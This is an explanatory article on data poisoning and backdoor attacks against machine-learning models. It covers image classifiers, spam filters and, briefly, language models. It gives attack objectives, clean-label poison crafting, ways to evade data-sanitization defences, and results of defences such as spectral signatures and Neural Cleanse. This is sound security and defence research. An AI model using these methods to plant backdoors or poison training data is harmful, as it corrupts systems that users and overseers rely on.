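# Data poisoning and backdoors in machine-learning training, especially in systems retrained on user input

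## What data poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers commonly plant backdoors by poisoning training data. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. The taxonomy dates an attack on spam filters to 2008 and the first backdoors, in image classifiers, to 2017.

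### How examples turn into behaviour

Suppose an online marketplace wants software to check sellers' photographs and block prohibited goods. Engineers collect example photographs for the software to learn from, rather than writing rules for what a prohibited item looks like. They give each photograph a label, the correct answer, which here is either "permitted" or "prohibited". They start with a mathematical function that takes in a photograph and outputs a guess, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A formula called the loss scores how far the guess is from the label, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that score. After many passes through the examples, the guesses mostly match the labels, and the function may also work on photographs outside the collection.

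In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's guess and $\ell$ the penalty for a bad guess. The sum has one term per example, and nothing in it marks a term as honest or planted. A seller who gets ten photographs into the collection has written ten terms of the formula that fixes the model's behaviour. Security agencies of several countries draw the same conclusion in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025): models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

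An attacker with enough computing power can calculate which poisoned examples to use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes this as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the developer's training run, which minimises the loss over clean and poisoned examples together. The outer problem is the attacker's search for the poisoned examples that make the trained model do worst on a separate set of inputs. The search takes a lot of computation because each change to the poison also changes the trained model. Attackers who stamp a trigger on some photographs skip this calculation, but their poison may work less well and be easier for a checker to spot.

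Training is one stage of a longer pipeline. The marketplace first collects photographs from its sellers, the web or a data set published by someone else. Staff, crowd workers or an automatic rule then label them. Filtering removes duplicates, broken files and anything that looks suspicious. After training the model, engineers test it on photographs they held back, then deploy it on real listings. Hours or weeks later, the marketplace collects new photographs and repeats the process.

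Some firms train a model from scratch. Others fine-tune a model, downloading one that someone else has trained and continuing its training on their own data, so they inherit whatever it already contains. Still others hire a contractor to do the training. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the customer then never learns what data the contractor used and can judge only the finished model, which a dishonest contractor will make sure is accurate.

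### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model perform badly. A rival of the marketplace might get thousands of photographs mislabeled, a method known as label flipping, until the model blocks teapots and allows weapons. This can take a large share of poisoned data, because the correctly labeled examples counteract the mislabeled ones. It is also hard to hide, since the marketplace will see its error rate rise.

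In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and behave normally on all others. Suppose a seller wants a model that screens for counterfeits to accept a particular photograph of a fake watch. The seller works out which training examples would change the model's classification of that photograph and gets them into the training data. The seller can then post the photograph unaltered. The attacker must know the target in advance, and the attack usually doesn't work for other counterfeits.

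A backdoor is reusable. To create one, the seller adds photographs of various prohibited goods to the training data, each with the same small mark in the corner and the label "permitted". During training, the model learns to associate the mark with "permitted". Honest photographs don't carry the mark, so none of them contradict this association, which is why a backdoor can need far fewer poisoned examples than general sabotage. Afterwards, the model permits any prohibited item whose photograph has the mark, including items the seller hadn't thought of when planting the examples. Similarly, a sticker can make a classifier misread a road sign.

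Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. That is accurate when the trigger is a mark that someone has to attach, but less accurate for language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) allows for attacks in which a person's name or a subject such as politics triggers the bad behaviour. Ordinary users then supply the trigger themselves, so the attacker does not need to interact with the system again.

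### Where the boundaries lie

Data poisoning changes a model's parameters, and its effect lasts until someone repairs or retrains the model. Many other attacks on machine learning leave the training data alone. In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters an input, such as a photograph, so that a sound model in use misjudges it. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that a language model reads while it works, such as a web page. The effect of either attack ends when the altered input or the injected text is removed.

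The term "data poisoning" is sometimes used more broadly. Some language-model systems look up documents when answering, and a false document in the collection they search can corrupt the answer without any training. INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists such retrieval systems among the attack surfaces of data poisoning. The definition above excludes attacks on them because the model itself does not change.

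Training data can also be damaged by accident. Labellers get tired, the same photograph enters the collection forty times, or a supplier switches from miles to kilometres without telling anyone. The world also changes, so last year's examples describe this year's listings badly. The resulting damage can look just like an attack. The NSA's rule of thumb is that a gradual decline in performance suggests natural change in the data, while an abrupt, dramatic one suggests an attacker. This catches clumsy sabotage, but it is little help against an attacker who adds poison slowly and no help against a backdoor that leaves everyday performance unchanged.

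### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers reach training data in different ways. Anyone can put text on the open web, but a crawler may not collect it, or a filter may remove it. An account on a service gives more direct access, because many services learn from what their users upload, click and rate. To manipulate a recommender, a system that chooses what to show each user, an attacker can create fake profiles, which are accounts made to feed it chosen clicks, views or ratings. Crowd workers control the labels they assign. Someone who contributes to a shared data set can affect every model whose developers download it. An insider can change stored data after it has passed all the checks, which is why the NSA wants organisations to guard data against their own staff as soon as it arrives.

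Attackers can often supply an example but not choose its label. The marketplace's staff may label every upload, or an antivirus program may label every suspicious file that people send in. The attacker then needs clean-label poisoning, in which every label looks correct to a human checker. This is possible because a model compares images through internal measurements that people do not see. An attacker can adjust the pixels in a picture of an ordinary teapot until those measurements nearly match the counterfeit watch's. Staff correctly label the teapot "permitted", and training on it makes the model more likely to classify the watch as permitted too. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than the ordinary kind, but regard them as the more realistic threat.

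Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the victim runs an unaltered training procedure on manipulated data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training code or the parameters directly, and so doesn't need to manipulate the data.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training, a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the model's design but not its parameters. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses these standard terms. An attacker without full knowledge can gather similar data, train a stand-in model and craft poison against it, and this poison often works on the real model too.

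White-box attacks are seldom realistic, but they show how much damage a defender could face in the worst case. According to Fendley and colleagues, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks against it. The success rates reported under that assumption depend partly on it, so it is a mistake to read them as forecasts.

### Measuring an attack

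The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training data. If 200 of the marketplace's 50,000 photographs are poisoned, the count is 200 and the rate is 0.4%. If the collection grows to 500,000 and the same 200 are poisoned, the rate falls to 0.04%, but the attacker's work stays the same. Experiments must determine whether an attack's success depends more on the count or the rate. If it depends mostly on the count, a larger data set offers no protection.

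Two more numbers describe what came out. Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary inputs, and a good backdoor leaves it unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor in a classifier it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(T(x_j)) = y_t\big]$$

where $T$ adds the trigger to an input, $y_t$ is the answer the attacker is after, and the bracket counts 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 when it does not. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, and with reason: a marked photograph of a teapot that comes out as "permitted" proves nothing. For a model that writes text there may be no single wrong answer to count, so researchers sometimes replace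 the 0 or 1 with a score in between, for instance for how insulting a reply is.

The invented figures below compare three versions of the marketplace's model: one trained on clean data, one on data with a fifth of the labels wrong at random, and one on data with 200 marked photographs.

| Test | Clean model | Flipped labels | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ordinary photographs of permitted goods: correctly passed | 97.0% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
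| 1,000 ordinary photographs of prohibited goods: correctly blocked | 94.0% | 78.0% | 93.8% |
| All 10,000 together: clean accuracy | 96.7% | 88.8% | 96.6% |
| The 1,000 prohibited goods again, with the mark added: wrongly passed | 6.1% | 22.1% | 98.5% |

Any engineer would notice the results in the middle column. The backdoored model trails the clean one by only a tenth of a percentage point, a gap small enough to be chance, and it would pass every test in the first three rows. Only the test in the last row reveals the backdoor, and the marketplace cannot run that test without knowing what the mark is. Running more of the ordinary tests would hardly help, because even if five of the 1,000 prohibited items happened to carry the mark, the share correctly blocked would drop by only about half a percentage point.

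Defenders can instead search the data for suspicious examples before training, change the training procedure so that no small group of examples has much influence, or examine the finished model and its inputs. A few training methods, called certified defences, come with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. One version splits the data into, say, 100 separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a model on each part and predicts the label that gets the most votes from the models. Each added example goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If a photograph gets 80 votes for "prohibited" and 20 for "permitted", 29 poisoned examples can at worst make it 51 to 49, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The drawback is that each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data.

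Data provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from, who changed it and which model used it. After an attack, it can help investigators find the source of the poisoned data and any other models trained on it, but it cannot show that a training example is harmless.

### Language models and retraining

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it scraped from the web. The text supplies its own labels, so whoever writes a page controls both the example and its label. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using far smaller and more carefully chosen data. Developers usually begin by training the model on written demonstrations of good responses. In preference tuning, which follows, people rate or compare the model's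 responses, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. A hundred planted examples would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection but 1% of a post-training set of 10,000. Poison from pretraining also has to survive all later training, a property that Fendley and colleagues call persistence.

Retraining means updating a deployed model on data gathered since it was last trained. The marketplace has good reason to retrain, since sellers bring new goods and new tricks every month. But each update gives an attacker another chance to watch how the current model behaves, adjust the poison and wait for the next round. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers made their poison after the model's release and relied on later updates. Retraining can also create a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it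 is later trained on. If the model misses a counterfeit and no buyer complains, the photograph may enter the next training set labelled "permitted". Over repeated rounds, such errors can make the model drift without any further help from the attacker. The NSA calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. For a system that updates every hour, most of that checking would have to be automatic.

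## An image classifier with a hidden trigger

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a hypothetical customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a neural network, a model made of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from the previous layer's numbers, and the last layers turn the features into an answer. The customer specifies the network's design, holds back some test images and accepts the trained network if it classifies enough of them correctly. The contractor can tamper with any part of the training, but Gu and colleagues mostly just poisoned the data.

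Their main test was a network that finds and classifies road signs in pictures taken from a car. The data set contained 8,612 pictures of American signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a small sticker onto the sign in each copy, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training data. They tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and trained a separate network for each. The results, in percent, were:

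| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Ordinary speed-limit signs read correctly | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0 | 88.3 | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A customer would probably accept any of these networks based on average accuracy alone, but checking each class might make them hesitate over the bomb network, which misread far more ordinary speed-limit signs than the clean network did.

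Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but the backdoor carried over to a physical object even though the network had trained only on stickers pasted in by software.

They then acted as a developer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. This developer keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The adapted network classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean American one. On marked signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network.

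The retraining had wiped out the layers that tied the mark to an answer, so the attacker could no longer choose which mistake the classifier made. But in the layers that the developer kept, some neurons, the units that compute single features, still responded to the mark and nothing else. When Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons 20-fold before handing the network over, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on unmarked signs also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful developer might notice.

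### Why training learns the mark

A stop sign with the sticker and the label "speed limit" produces a large loss, because everything else in the picture indicates "stop". Training could lower that loss by teaching the model to classify red octagons as speed limits, but this would raise the loss on every correctly labeled stop sign. Teaching the model to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed limit does not raise the loss on clean pictures, since none of them has the sticker.

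The arithmetic is easiest to see in a very simple classifier, which gives each pixel a weight and adds up the weighted brightnesses. In each round, training changes the weight of pixel $k$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\, x_{ik}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the brightness of that pixel in image $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's class, and $y_i$ is 1 if the label is that class and 0 if not. Suppose the mark is a bright spot in a corner that is otherwise always black. Then $x_{ik}$ is zero for every honest image, and only the poisoned images are left in the sum. For each of them $y_i$ is 1 and $p_i$ is less than 1, so they all push the weight up. The push fades only as the model comes to give marked images the attacker's label.

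Gu and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits. They checked that the bottom right corner was always dark, lit one pixel there and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At most 0.09% of marked digits failed to get the attacker's label, and the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Classifiers other than neural networks can learn the shortcut too. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square on pictures of digits and clothes and trained three older kinds of classifier, two of which work much like the simple one above. With 5% to 20% of the data poisoned, the classifiers put between 96.7% and 100% of marked test images in the attacker's class.

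### Poison with correct labels

This depends on the label being wrong. If a marked picture really does show a speed-limit sign, the model can predict the label from the sign, so $p_i$ is already close to 1 and the mark's weight barely grows. An attacker who can't choose labels has to make the rest of the picture less useful for predicting the label. Before adding the mark, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2018) distorted each picture slightly, in a way that confuses networks more than people, so that the mark became the easiest way to predict the label.

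Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did without a mark altogether. Theirs is targeted poisoning. Call the picture that the attacker wants misclassified $t$, say of a fish, and take an ordinary picture $b$ of a dog. The attacker looks for a poison picture

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the features in the network's next-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A program alternates between the two, nudging the features towards the fish and then the pixels back towards the dog. A human checker sees a dog and labels it "dog".

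The attack works best against a developer who downloads a network, freezes its features and trains only the last layer. That layer draws a boundary between dogs and fish in the space of features. The poison lies right next to the target fish but has the label "dog", so training rotates the boundary, by 23 degrees on average, to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too. Shafahi and colleagues added one poison to 1,800 clean pictures and repeated this for 1,099 different targets. The attack worked every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The success rate was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could accommodate almost any labels.

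When the developer retrains every layer, a single poison fails. Training corrects the early layers so that the poison's features look like a dog's again, while the fish's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues instead used about 50 poisons made from different base pictures, and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. Because every poison contained some of the target's pixels, the network could not easily separate the poisons from the target. About 60% of their attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded, on a small network that classified only 74.5% of clean test pictures correctly.

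A more general method came from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*. They started from what an attacker would do with control over labels, which is simply to add the target picture to the training data with the wrong label. During training, that example would contribute a gradient, a list giving how much the loss changes with each parameter. The attacker can't add the example, but can try to produce the same gradient with other pictures. If $g_t$ is the gradient from the mislabelled target and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients from the poisons, whose labels are correct, the attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

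$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. Each training step that fits the poisons then also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the target.

The attacker computes this match for one finished network, while the victim's network starts from random parameters that change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues found that the alignment stayed positive throughout the victim's training with poisoned data, but not with clean data. To keep the poison effective, they also randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the pictures while adjusting them, as the victim's training program would. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, poisoning 1% of the data succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 1.25% for the Poison Frogs objective.

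The method was also fast enough to use on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Poisoning 0.05% of it, with no pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, worked 80% of the time and took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that an earlier method would need more than 500 days. They also tested the attack on a commercial Google service whose workings they couldn't see. The wrong answer came first in one run out of five and was among the top five answers in every run.

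### How the attacks fare outside their original tests

Each of these attacks performed best in tests that its inventors designed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four attacks in close copies of their original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. The success rate of Poison Frogs fell from 92% to 51% under a standard training recipe with random flips and crops, and to 7% when they kept the original recipe but flipped the target picture left to right. This is a problem for an attacker whose target is a physical object, since a camera is unlikely to capture it from exactly the planned angle. Some of the "clean" poison images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

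They then put six attacks through a common test on CIFAR-10, with random targets, 100 trials and pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope are refinements of Poison Frogs that surround the target with several poisons in feature space. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses pictures whose features match those of marked pictures, so the mark itself never appears in the training data. Success rates, in percent:

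| Attack | Original set-up | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | not rerun | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not rerun | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

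Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the data set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%, and success rates changed with no consistent trend. The poisoning rate alone therefore doesn't describe how strong an attacker is.

These results cover clean-label attacks and are not evidence that a visible mark with a wrong label, as in BadNets, is fragile. Clean-label attacks have also improved since 2020, so the near-zero figures from that year are out of date. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested four newer clean-label backdoors that poison only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. In networks trained from scratch without a defence, all four succeeded on 90% to 94% of marked pictures.

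### Searching the data for poison

The obvious defence is to find and delete the poisoned examples. Looking at the pixels isn't enough, because pictures of the same thing already differ so much. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at the network's features instead. They reasoned that the network would amplify a mark that predicts the label so well, which should make marked pictures stand out.

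The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one class at a time, say everything with the label "cat". For each picture $x_i$ in the class, the network's late features form a vector $R(x_i)$. The defender subtracts the class average $\bar{R}$ from each vector and stacks the results into a matrix. The top singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction in which the class varies most. If some of the "cats" are really marked cars, that direction tends to run from the cats to the cars. Each picture then gets the score

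$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender deletes the pictures with the highest scores, about one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons that seems plausible. Finally, the defender trains a new network from scratch on what is left.

In one test, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the variation along the top direction (its singular value) from 1,017 to 1,884. Along the next direction, it rose only from 892 to 1,031. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. The cleaning often removed all of them, and the retrained network misclassified marked pictures about as rarely as one trained without poisoned pictures.

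Tran and colleagues also proved that this works if the squared distance between the average features of the poisoned and clean pictures is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. For a class that is 5% poison, the averages must be about eleven standard deviations apart to meet this condition. The constant is loose, but the condition suggests that an attacker could try to keep the poison's features close to those of the clean pictures.

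In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) tested whether spectral signatures could detect their backdoor. The test favored the defender, who already knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 of its 800 pictures. For most pairs of classes, the method flagged none of the 100 poisoned pictures. In the best case, it flagged about half.

Activation clustering, another defence from 2018, starts from the same kind of features but sorts each class into two groups of similar pictures and treats the smaller group as poison. In the tests by Han and colleagues, it cut the success rate of Narcissus, a backdoor with a faint pattern over the whole picture, from 91% to 4%. But it made practically no difference to three other backdoors, for which the attackers had carefully chosen which pictures to poison.

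An attacker who knows about the filter can also design poisoned examples to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked simple text classifiers, including a spam filter, to raise their overall error rate. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that the examples made each other look normal, and searched only among examples that would pass the common outlier tests. With 3% of the data poisoned, the spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. Outlier tests use an example's position relative to other data, though some spam filters instead measure the example's effect on the model.

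There may be a limit to what any search for such traces can find. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed a mathematical model of very wide networks and a different kind of trace, the curvature of the loss as the input changes. If the poison shifts the model's output on a marked input by $\Delta f$, the trace has size

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

where $r$ is the distance between the marked input and the poisoned examples, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. When $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, the backdoor works at nearly full strength and the trace all but disappears. Real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed a similar gap, with backdoors that worked at poisoning rates too low for the trace to show. Granziol could weaken them by penalising the network for being sensitive to small changes in its input, but the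 penalty always reduced accuracy.

### Cleaning with features the poison never touched

Both spectral signatures and activation clustering take their features from a network already trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, asked how much this matters, using an attack called FLIP that changes only labels. The attacker first trains networks with an ordinary backdoor, in which marked trucks are labeled "deer", and records how their parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for label changes on unmarked pictures that make a network's parameters change in nearly the same way. Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. The resulting network classified 99.7% of marked trucks as deer, although no training picture contained the mark.

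They treated a label as suspicious if the pictures with the most similar features had other labels. They measured this rule by the chance that it rated a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a dog-to-cat attack, the rule scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network not trained on these labels. As a control, they trained a network of the same design as the poisoned one on clean labels, and the rule scored 0.995 with its features. The low score therefore came from training on the wrong labels, which had shaped the features until those labels looked right, and not from the network's design.

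Their best check compares each picture with the average of every class. To catch 90% of the wrong labels on trucks, it deleted 69 correctly labelled pictures, while activation clustering deleted 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. Deleting somewhat more pictures, 2,981 in all, and then retraining cut the attack's success rate to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%. Dogs and cats were harder because they look alike, and the attack's success rate on them fell from 94.7% to 24.3%.

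Dey and Islam warn against choosing a defence by its detection score, because the score covers the whole ranking and a defender deletes only the top of it. On dogs and cats, an established label checker scored slightly higher than their own (0.959 against 0.951), but after the same number of deletions the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with the established checker and 26% with theirs. Their method did poorly when the attacker knew about the check and made only label changes that the check would rate as plausible. It caught 1.4% of those changes, while the cruder rule about similar pictures caught 58.5%.

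Fresh features help less when the labels are right and the pixels are wrong. For that case, Han and colleagues assume that the defender has a few examples whose status is certain, including some known poisons. Their method, SAGE, uses features from a network trained on a separate set of pictures and estimates the probability that picture $i$ is poisoned as

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

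where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and verified example $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean example, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

The CIFAR-10 tests used 22 verified examples: two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisons. Against Poison Frogs, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, deleted no more than 2% of the data and left the attacks with success rates of 5% or less. Against one version of Witches' Brew, a rival method reached the same 5% but deleted about 20,000 pictures, while SAGE deleted about 900. Backdoors were harder to remove. The table shows success rates after cleaning, in percent. It includes SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that first evens out the normal variation within a class.

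| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 34.0 |

A backdoor that still works a third of the time is a serious problem. It is also unclear how a defender would get the two known poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. A defender would probably have to suspect an attack first, then run a forensic investigation to find the two poisons.

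### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished network may never see the training data. Neural Cleanse, a method by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), looks for the backdoor in the network itself. It takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network put every picture into that class. In symbols, it looks for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to cover, and a pattern $\Delta$ to cover them with, that minimise

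$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean pictures $x$. Here $y$ is the class under test, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term penalises large patches. Turning any sign into a warning sign should take a patch that covers much of the picture. If a patch the size of a Post-it note turns any sign into a speed limit, there is probably a backdoor. The method therefore compares the patch sizes for all classes and flags any class whose patch is far smaller than is typical.

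The defender can also use the patch to repair the network by stamping it on clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and training the network a little further on them. These pictures are the counterexamples that were missing when the network learned the shortcut.

The search relies on the trigger being small and working on every class. The faint pattern Dey and Islam used covers the whole picture and changes 951 of 1,024 pixels, so there may be no small patch to find. A backdoor that affects only trucks could also escape, because there need not be a small patch that works on all the other classes. Targeted poisoning has no trigger to find. Neural Cleanse also needs clean pictures, about 1,000 according to Han and colleagues. The search is harder still with language models, because words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can.

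### Outvoting the poison

Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi (2020), is the certified defence in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. It doesn't try to detect poisoning. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part based on its own pixels, so adding a picture never moves the others.

Suppose 50 models vote on a road sign, with 35 for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 3 for "warning". Each poisoned picture that an attacker inserts affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two. Eleven such pictures could bring the vote to 24 against 23, with "stop" still winning, but a twelfth could change the result. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker alters existing pictures, covering only five alterations, because an altered picture may move from one part of the training data to another and so affect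 two models.

The guarantee holds no matter how natural the poison looks, whether its label is correct or how much the attacker knows. It also covers marked pictures, since the defender can count the votes on the marked picture itself.

Splitting the training data among many models lowers accuracy. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each learns from about 1,000 pictures instead of 50,000. Levine and Feizi reported that the vote was right on about 70% of test pictures, whereas the ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained reached 92% to 93%. Using more models adds votes, but each model trains on less data and makes more mistakes, so the winning margins can shrink. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from few examples, the guarantee covered more than 500 inserted pictures for at least half of the test set. For CIFAR-10 it covered nine, fewer than the 250 that Tran and colleagues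 used to plant their backdoor in the same data set.

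## Spam filters and anomaly detectors that retrain on what they receive

The image classifiers in the previous section learned from a fixed dataset. A spam filter has to keep learning, because both spammers and legitimate senders change their wording. An organisation may therefore retrain its filter every week on the mail it has received, which means a spammer can add to the training data just by sending email.

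*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and the filter always learned the attacker's messages as spam, their correct label. The attacker wanted to make the filter block good mail. A user who keeps losing good mail may turn the filter off and let all the spam through again. An attacker might also want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

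### How a word becomes suspicious

SpamBayes gives each word a score, which is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in good mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{S_w/S}{S_w/S + G_w/G}$$

Here $S$ is the number of spam messages in the training data, $S_w$ is the number of those that contain the word, and $G$ and $G_w$ are the same counts for good mail. The score ranges from 0 for a word found only in good mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. If a word has appeared only a few times, the filter moves its score towards a neutral value. The filter then combines up to 150 of a message's most informative word scores into one number. By default, it labels a message good if that number is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

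Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "scaffolding" appears in 20 good messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 2/22, or 0.09. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing the word, which make up 1% of the enlarged training data. The word's rate in spam rises to 102 in 5,100, or 2%, while its rate in good mail stays at 0.4%, so its score rises to 0.83. A common word such as "meeting", found in 500 good messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09. Adding 100 spam messages that contain "meeting" raises its rate in spam to only 2.9%, against 10% in good mail, so its score rises to only 0.23.

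The poisoning rate is the same for both words, but the effect on each depends on how many poisoned messages there are relative to honest messages that contain it. Business mail is full of names of people, companies and products, which are mostly rare words.

Each word's score is independent of the others, so an attacker can poison thousands of words with a single message. Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack and tested it on a filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the energy company Enron. In one version, each attack message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. After training on 101 such messages, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail.

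Nelson repeated the test in a 2010 doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, and got 37%. The figure was only 18% with an ordinary English dictionary, because it lacks the slang and misspellings people use in email. It was 96% for a hypothetical attacker who could include every possible word.

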